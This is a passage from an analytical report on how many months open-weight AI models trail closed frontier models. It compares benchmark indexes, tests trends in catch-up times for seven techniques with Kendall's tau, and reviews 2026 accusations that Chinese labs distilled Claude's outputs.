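| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Level with a closed model from April | 95 days, counted to the release of the weights |
| Epoch AI's index (preliminary) | Between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 133–161 days |
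| FrontierMath | Below GPT-5.2 Pro | More than 217 days |

The second and fourth rows are scaling01's calculations. By interpolating between the two neighbouring models, scaling01 estimates a lag of about 1.5 months on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and 5.3 months on Epoch AI's index.

The two indexes weight tests differently. Artificial Analysis sets the weights in its Intelligence Index by hand, and 58% of the total goes to tests of agents and short programming tasks, which are Kimi K3's strengths. Epoch AI's index accounts for how hard each test is and how well it separates similar models, and it includes advanced mathematics, where Kimi K3 was weak. In scaling01's view, the Intelligence Index measures everyday usefulness more than general ability. A company choosing a coding assistant might reasonably prefer it for that reason.

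The longer lag is also uncertain, because Epoch AI had not yet published a score for Kimi K3. scaling01 calculated one from the few results available, some of them Moonshot's own, with a 90% range of 153.9 to 158.2 points. On the scale of Epoch AI's May data, the bottom of that range is close to GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, and the top is close to GPT-5.5, from April 2026. The lag could therefore have been anywhere from about three to seven months.

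In a joint government assessment of cyberattack ability by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The article does not name the American models, so the difference cannot be converted into a lag in months.

Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on their own tests, but they still preferred Fable for daily work. They attribute this preference partly to the products Anthropic has built around its models and partly to the limits of benchmarks.

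### Gaps measured on release day

The web page *How far behind is open-source AI?* applies the Intelligence Index to models from every year. Its chart shows the gap falling from a peak of 9.8 months, with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, to between 2 and 3.5 months. The smallest gap is 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI placed eight months behind.

The peak lag depends heavily on the index. In Epoch AI's October 2025 data, DeepSeek V3 scored 132.3, above the 130.0 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was the best closed model until o1-mini. DeepSeek V3 came out 105 days after o1-mini, which makes the lag 3.4 months, about a third of the figure on the chart. One likely reason for the difference is that the Intelligence Index uses tests chosen to separate the models of 2026. According to the index's page, models from 2023 score so low on these tests that their order is unreliable. The same problem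 may affect models from 2024.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses a different index from the same company, the Progress Index, which is designed for comparisons over time. He counts to the day when the weights became public:

| Open model | Lag when the weights came out (days) |
|---|---:|
| Llama 3.1-405B (July 2024) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 95 |
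| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | 175 |

These five models show no clear trend. The last one is the best American open model but not the best open model overall, so its lag is more useful for comparing countries. On 3 December 2026, it was 177 days behind the closed frontier, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown from 64 days to 93 because 29 days had passed without a better open model. Measuring on release day gives each open model's shortest lag because it leaves out the wait for the next one. Epoch AI's 2026 average includes that wait, which is one reason it is longer than most of the gaps on the Intelligence Index chart.

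Extending these lines into the future is risky. In *Prediction*, Dborin used the lag on the Intelligence Index to forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. On that day, by Raschka's count, the best open model trailed Claude Fable 5.2 by 337 points to 368.

### Whether catch-up time halves with each era

Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. They use different tests for each era and measure how long open models took to surpass that era's first important closed model. They conclude that the time halves with each era.

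| Era | Closed model | Open model that passed it | Days | Months |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 (30 November 2022) | Llama-3.1-405B (23 July 2024) | 601 | 19.7 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview (12 September 2024) | R1-0528 (28 May 2025) | 258 | 8.5 |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) | Kimi K2.6 (20 April 2026) | 147 | 4.8 |
| Agents | GPT-5.2 (11 December 2025) | GLM-5.2 (16 June 2026) | 187 | 6.1 |

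Here the first interval starts with ChatGPT's release. The second is 43% as long as the first, and the third is 57% as long as the second, so the claim of halving is roughly right for these pairs. If GPT-5.2 is the target instead, the last interval is 72% as long as the one before. GPT-5.2 did better than Claude Opus 4.5 on the researchers' own tests, but they treat Opus as the start of the era because most experts do, citing its reliability.

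Three eras give only two ratios between successive lags, and both depend on which open models are chosen, in hindsight, as the match. Mixtral matched GPT-3.5 on standard tests and in blind votes about a year after ChatGPT's release, and the original R1 matched o1 in mathematics and in blind votes 130 days after o1-preview. Using these two models instead gives lags of about 12 months, 4 months and 5 to 6 months, a sharp fall followed by a slight rise, much as in the threshold study.

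Cloutier and colleagues doubt that safety testing at closed labs has made recent lags look too short, because testing also delayed earlier releases. GPT-4 came out 218 days after it finished training, while Claude Fable 5 came out about 114 days after the date on which they assume the related model Mythos finished training.

Frontier labs have also sped up. The average time between their major releases fell from 213 days in the first era to 120 in the second and 51 in the third. Dividing each catch-up time by the release interval of its era gives 2.8, 2.2 and 2.9 releases, or 3.7 with GPT-5.2 as the target. Open developers caught up with a given model faster, but frontier labs still released about as many new ones in the meantime.

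### Why the studies disagree about the direction

| Source | Period | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold study | January 2025 to 2026 | Growing |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | December 2024 to June 2026 | Shrinking |
| Cloutier and colleagues | 2022 to 2026 | Halving with each era |
| Epoch AI | 2023 to May 2026 | Roughly steady |
| AISI (hacking only) | 2025 to July 2026 | Shrinking |

The first two rows disagree most sharply, largely because their trends start at different models. DeepSeek released V3 and R1 only 25 days apart, but V3 has the widest gap on the Intelligence Index chart and R1 marks the smallest gap in the threshold study. A trend that starts at V3 is therefore likely to show the gap shrinking, while one that starts at R1 is likely to show it growing.

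R1 was also an unusual starting point because it reproduced a new technique that improved scores on mathematics and science exams, which made up much of the testing at the time. Later tests gave more weight to long tasks with tools, so open developers had to catch up again on those tasks.

Unlike the others, Cloutier and colleagues fix a target, such as o1-preview, and time how long it stays ahead of open models. This interval can shrink even as the best open model falls further behind the newest closed one, if closed labs are improving faster too. The Intelligence Index chart has a similar limit. In June 2026, it showed GLM-5.2 lagging by 3.4 months, the time since GPT-5.4 had reached the same score of 51, but the best closed model had already reached 60.

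An index's scale can also produce a trend. The Intelligence Index cannot go above 100, so the leaders have less room to improve as they approach the top, while Epoch AI's index has no upper limit. When scaling01 extrapolated the trends for Chinese and American models, the Chinese models overtook the American ones in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index but never on Epoch AI's. The limit explains only part of this difference, because Moonshot and Z.ai still had faster peak rates of improvement than the American labs after scaling01 stretched the top of the Intelligence Index to correct for it. Scaling01 suggests that the two companies may have trained on closed models' outputs or focused on abilities that score well on this index.

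## Whether the lags have shortened since 2022

Open developers have copied new techniques quickly throughout the period, and seven cases are not enough to show that they have become quicker. Working imitations of the newest techniques appeared somewhat sooner than those of earlier ones, but downloadable models trained to have the same abilities did not. Open models may also be matching the originals' scores faster than before, though the older data are poor.

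### The seven techniques side by side

The table lists the techniques in order of introduction and gives every lag in days. The first figure in a cell is the main one. Figures in brackets come from a looser or stricter reading of the same criterion. An asterisk means the original had no launch score, so the comparison uses later scores.

| Technique | Introduced | Working equivalent | Trained open weights | Matched score | Held-out match | Full recipe |
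|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF chat | 30 Nov 2022 | 120 | 149 (213–243) | 373* | 376 | 721–731 (≤372) |
| Image input | 14 Mar 2023 | 18–47 | 18–47 (−72 to −42) | 537–566* | Not measured | ≥537 (18–47) |
| Long context | 11 May 2023 | −6 (113–142) | −6 (113–142) | No launch score | Not measured | 113–142 |
| Function calling | 13 Jun 2023 | ≤156 (−17) | ≤156 (257–258) | 175* | Not measured | Undated |
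| Reasoning | 12 Sep 2024 | 69–79 | 69–79 (130) | 69–79 (130) | 130 | 122–213 (69–79) |
| Computer use | 22 Oct 2024 | −204 to −175 | 71–101 (59) | 71–101 | Not measured | 283–313 |
| Deep research | 2 Feb 2025 | 2 (≤−399) | ≤227 (289) | ≤227 (149–179); unfinished on BrowseComp, >227 | Not measured | 289 |

The long-context row covers only the step to 100,000 tokens, because adding the step to a million would count one technique twice. The column for trained open weights includes weights that people had to request from Meta. If it excluded them, LLaVA would have no figure, and the lag for chat would be Llama 2-Chat's 213–243 days instead of StableVicuna's 149.

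Chat and reasoning are the only techniques for which an open reproduction has matched the original on held-out tests. The lag for reasoning is about a third of the lag for chat, but two cases cannot establish a trend.

A limit of 180 days allows a fair comparison of old and new techniques, because all seven had been out for at least 22 months by December 2026. All four techniques from 2022 and 2023 had trained open weights within that limit, compared with two of the three from 2024 and 2025. The trend is reversed for matched scores, which came within 180 days for one of the three older techniques that have a figure and two of the three newer ones. Either comparison would change a lot if a single technique moved across the limit.

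### Testing for a trend

Kendall's tau measures how consistently one quantity rises or falls with another. For every pair of techniques, one checks whether the later technique had the longer lag or the shorter one. If C is the number of pairs in which the later lag is longer, D the number in which it is shorter, and n the number of techniques,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

A tau of −1 would mean that every technique had a shorter lag than all the techniques before it, and +1 would mean that every technique had a longer one. Only the order of the lags matters, so one very long lag cannot dominate the result, and rough dates usually do not distort it. Here, overlapping ranges count as ties, which add to neither C nor D, and a limit such as "at most 156 days" counts as 156 days.

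For working equivalents, the count goes as follows:

| Technique | Lag (days) | Later techniques with a longer lag | Later techniques with a shorter lag |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RLHF chat | 120 | 1 | 5 |
| Image input | 18–47 | 2 | 3 |
| Long context | −6 | 3 | 1 |
| Function calling | 156 | 0 | 3 |
| Reasoning | 69–79 | 0 | 2 |
| Computer use | −204 to −175 | 1 | 0 |
| Deep research | 2 | – | – |
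| Total | | 7 | 14 |

Tau is therefore (7 − 14)/21, or −0.33. If a technique's date had nothing to do with its lag, all 5,040 possible orders of the seven lags would be equally likely, and a tau at least this far from zero would occur 38% of the time.

With seven techniques, tau has to be at least about 0.71 in size to be significant at the 5% level, so at most three of the 21 pairs can go against the trend. Of all possible orderings, 3.0% are at least that consistent in either direction. Allowing a fourth exception would raise the share to 6.9%. With six techniques, tau has to reach 0.87 in size, and with five it has to be exactly 1 or −1.

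The next table repeats the test with other start dates. The earliest starts are InstructGPT for chat, the Flamingo paper for images and Google's launch for deep research. The latest starts are general access for images, the full o1 for reasoning and Operator for computer use. The last column leaves out function calling, the weakest case, because only the latest possible date for its first open version is known and its sign depends on whether Gorilla counts.

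| Criterion | Techniques | Main starts | Earliest starts | Latest starts | Without function calling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Working equivalent | 7 | −0.33 | −0.62 | −0.29 | −0.47 |
| Trained open weights | 7 | +0.29 | −0.29 | +0.10 | +0.27 |
| Matched score | 6 | −0.40 | – | −0.13 | −0.30 |
| Full recipe | 6 | −0.33 | −0.27 | −0.13 | −0.33 |

The matched-score row has no value for the earliest starts because choosing an earlier original, such as Flamingo, would also change the score to match.

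None of these values reaches its significance threshold. The closest is −0.62, and chance alone would produce a value at least that far from zero about 7% of the time. Selectively accepting early candidates can still produce a significant result. Tau for working equivalents is −0.71 if Gorilla counts as function calling and gpt-researcher counts as a deep-research agent. But a definition loose enough to include Gorilla should probably also include BLIP-2 as image input, which brings tau back to −0.52.

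For trained open weights, whether the lags have lengthened or shortened depends on the start dates used. Counting chat from InstructGPT and images from Flamingo adds about 10 to 12 months to the two oldest lags, enough to turn a slight rise into a slight fall.

Whether lags for full recipes have shortened or lengthened depends on how strictly one treats training data written by proprietary models. DR Tulu counts as a full recipe even though its training began with examples written by GPT-5. By the same rule, LLaVA should count, since GPT-4 wrote its examples. Using LLaVA's lag of 18–47 days instead of Molmo's 537 changes tau from −0.33 to +0.20.

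Matched scores give the best evidence that lags have shortened. Tau is negative in every version, and the older lags of 373, 537–566 and 175 days are mostly longer than the newer ones of 69 to 227 days. However, all three older figures use scores published after the launch. The 537–566-day lag is also probably too long, because Molmo's developers compared it with GPT-4o, which is newer than GPT-4V, the model whose score it was supposed to match.

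These tests do not show that the lags have stayed the same, because with so few cases they can detect only a nearly perfect trend. The techniques are also not independent, because a deep-research agent relies on reasoning and on searching with tools, and progress on one helps with the next. The safer conclusion is that quick imitation is not new, since by the main figures open developers had a working equivalent of every technique, including the oldest, within about five months.

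### Five explanations for the differences

Factors other than a technique's age could also affect its lag. Copying might be faster if the original lab published its method, if a scaffold was enough to reproduce the technique, if the original's outputs were available as training data, or if the copy needed little compute. The costs below exclude training the existing models that developers built on, except for StoryWriter, where the figure is for training the base model.

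| Technique | Did the original lab publish its method? | Was a scaffold enough? | Could others train on its outputs? | Cost of an open version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF chat | Yes | No | Yes | $300 (Vicuna) |
| Image input | No, but DeepMind had published Flamingo | Perhaps | Not at first | $220–340 (LLaVA) |
| Long context | No | No | Not needed | $200,000 (StoryWriter) |
| Function calling | No | Partly | Yes | Unknown |
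| Reasoning | Only in outline | No | Answers, but not the full reasoning | $294,000 (R1) |
| Computer use | No | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Deep research | Only in outline | Yes | Yes | $54,000 (DR Tulu, last stage) |

How much the original lab published explains little of the difference in lags. OpenAI described RLHF in detail ten months before it released ChatGPT and hid most of what it did for o1, yet open developers reproduced reasoning faster than chat on all five criteria. DeepSeek had already developed a suitable training algorithm of its own, so open developers did not need OpenAI to publish everything.

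A fifth possible explanation, the supply of good open base models, fits these two cases better, since Vicuna depended on LLaMA and R1 on DeepSeek V3's base model. But base models have improved every year, so if they were the main constraint, the lag before trained open weights appeared should have shrunk steadily. Deep research is the clearest exception, with a lag of up to 227 days even though base models were much stronger than in 2023. Alibaba also had to generate difficult search questions and build a stable training environment.

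Scaffolds account for the apparent shortening of lags to working equivalents. Computer use and deep research, the two newest techniques, are the only two that a programmer could clearly imitate with a scaffold alone. Without them, the remaining five lags, from oldest technique to newest, are 120, 18–47, −6, 156 and 69–79 days. The newer technique has the longer lag in five of the ten pairs and the shorter lag in the other five, so tau is zero. The short lags for the two newest techniques therefore probably reflect the kind of technique that labs were introducing more than any increase in open developers' speed.

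Access to outputs made the first chat models cheap to reproduce, but it does not explain why some copies took longer than others. Alibaba released a reasoning model within 79 days of o1-preview, although OpenAI had hidden that model's full reasoning. Its deep-research model took much longer, even though OpenAI's agent was producing reports for subscribers throughout that time.

Computing cost does not predict the order either. R1 cost about a thousand times as much as Vicuna, but the two had nearly the same lag. Both sums are small for a large company. Seven cases are enough to show that an explanation fails on its own, but too few to separate the contributions of five overlapping explanations.

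### Catching up with a tenth of the computing power

Matching a frontier lab in every area costs far more than copying one of its techniques. In April 2026, Epoch AI asked whether companies with about a tenth of the frontier labs' computing power could keep up by using it more efficiently. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

Epoch AI considers three ways to catch up: inventing better methods, copying the frontier labs' methods, and training on their models' outputs. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer companies more than it helps the frontier labs. If both groups save the same proportion of their computing, a tenfold difference between them remains.

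Epoch AI doubts that poorer companies can innovate faster than richer ones. Limited resources may push them to find more efficient methods, as DeepSeek did, but finding and testing new methods also takes a lot of compute, and the richest labs can hire away good researchers.

Outside teams can approach a frontier system's performance within months. When Google DeepMind presented its protein-shape predictor AlphaFold 2, outsiders knew only the broad outline of the design. Within about seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold. It scored about 80% on a measure of how well predicted shapes agree with real ones, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2, according to Epoch AI's reading of a published chart. RoseTTAFold used roughly half as much computing for training.

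The lag for AlphaFold 2, like those for the language-model techniques, depends on how it is defined. RoseTTAFold is a working equivalent but did not match AlphaFold 2's score. Its paper came out on 15 July 2021, the same day as DeepMind's full description, so the lag from publication to a working equivalent is zero.

Several other labs also released reasoning models within months of OpenAI. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic needed only about two weeks to rebuild the technique after OpenAI announced o1. If true, a well-equipped lab can reproduce the technique much faster than public release dates suggest.

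Even so, Epoch AI doubts that copying methods can make up for a tenfold difference in computing power. A company that understood a new method immediately would still need perhaps three months for a training run, while the frontier labs kept improving. MiniMax and Z.ai use more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they still have to find out for themselves what works, even though they can watch others. Frontier labs can also copy open developers, and more easily, because open developers' models are public.

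Distillation looks more promising. Epoch AI thinks it could cut the computing needed for broad ability several-fold, and for a narrow skill by much more. For example, the open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on about a sixth as much text. Its developers also made other improvements, so sixfold is an upper limit on the reduction from distillation. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that all three methods together probably would not close a tenfold gap, although a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could change that.

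This helps explain why open developers can copy individual techniques within weeks but remain months behind on whole models. Epoch AI also guesses that the overall computing gap has not changed much, which would explain why the capability gap has held fairly steady. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), by contrast, calls it surprising that closed labs' computing advantage has not produced a growing lead. Epoch AI expects the computing gap to widen over the next few years as American companies build enormous data centres and export controls limit China's supply of chips.

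### Accusations of distillation in 2026

If followers depend on their rivals' outputs, a short lag may be weak evidence of what they could build alone. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies: MiniMax (more than 13 million), Moonshot (3.4 million) and DeepSeek (150,000). The companies sought abilities including reasoning, tool use and, in Moonshot's case, computer use. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

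The numbers in later accusations were larger. In June, AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) described a letter in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest such campaign it knew of. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July.

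The amount of training these exchanges could support is uncertain. Epoch AI assumes about 10,000 tokens per exchange, so ten million exchanges would yield 100 billion tokens. At that rate, the exchanges attributed to Alibaba would yield about 1.5 trillion. DeepSeek needed only about four billion tokens to train its small copies of R1. These amounts are large enough to matter if the companies trained on the exchanges and the answers were good.

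The companies have made few public replies. TechInformed reported that none of the three companies accused in February had responded by publication. In June, Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). In July, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale to build Kimi K3 (Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

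Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a new frontier model in just 15 days, the time he counted between the two releases (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). By scaling01's dates, the interval was 37 days. Either is very short for training a large model from scratch, so Xian's reply is a good argument against the idea that Kimi K3 was mainly a copy of Fable 5. It does not rule out distillation, because a company could add a rival's outputs late in post-training and could have used older Claude models before that.

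The Chinese government has also rejected the accusations. In July, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was common in both countries. In September, three US agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in an advisory. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the ministry called the claims groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them.

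Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence, which consists largely of account records that Anthropic holds. OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity, which makes the existence of such campaigns more believable. But Anthropic competes with the accused companies and has used the accusations to argue for export controls on chips. Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist quoted in TechInformed, suggested that building a case for such controls might explain the timing of the accusations. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* adds that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

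The campaigns of May to July 2026 came too late to shorten any lag in the combined table, whose latest open version, DR Tulu, was released in November 2025. Anthropic's February announcement gives no start dates, so earlier distillation from Claude could have helped some of the entries. An older suspicion of distillation concerns R1, which OpenAI began investigating with Microsoft soon after DeepSeek released it. DeepSeek denies deliberately pretraining on OpenAI's outputs.

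The accusations matter more for the recent comparisons of whole models. If distillation has kept open models close to the frontier, better detection could lengthen their lag. The researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that the effect would be large. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026), he credits constant distillation with a large part of the catching up so far, but argues that it matters less as models learn more from their own trial and error. By mid-2026, Interconnects predicted that changes such as new regulation of distillation would not decide the balance between open and closed models.

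### Techniques missing from the list

The seven techniques are famous because frontier labs announced them and many people wanted copies. A method that a lab uses without announcing, such as a better way of filtering training data, never appears on such a list. Outsiders may not know there is anything to reproduce, so its lag could be very long.

This selection can hide a trend. Suppose frontier labs invent ten techniques a year. Open developers take 6 months to copy each technique the labs disclose and 24 months to discover each secret one independently. If the labs disclose eight of the ten in 2022, the average lag is (8 × 6 + 2 × 24)/10, or 9.6 months. If they disclose only four in 2025, the average rises to 16.8 months. A list of only the disclosed techniques would show an average lag of 6 months in both years.

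The list also leaves out techniques that open developers introduced first. Epoch AI mentions two from DeepSeek, GRPO and a more efficient form of attention called MLA. Leaving out such techniques makes open developers look more like followers than they are.

A better sample would start with the techniques rather than their reproductions. Researchers could choose a fixed group of frontier labs and collect every new technique in their papers, release notes and safety reports since 2022. They would define each technique before searching for reproductions, then draw the same number of techniques at random from each year. Two people could date the reproductions independently and compare their answers.

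Techniques that have not been reproduced would stay in the sample as right-censored lags. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, can include these lags without guessing when they will end. Secret methods could be added later if a paper, a court case or a former employee reveals when a lab began using them. Some would remain hidden, so the researchers should also record the share of each year's launches that came with an explanation of the method. A fall in that share would suggest that the sample had begun to miss more of the slow cases.

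A sample of 30 techniques whose lags had all finished would be large enough for a tau like the −0.33 for working equivalents to be significant at the 5% level, since the threshold at that sample size is about 0.26 in absolute value.
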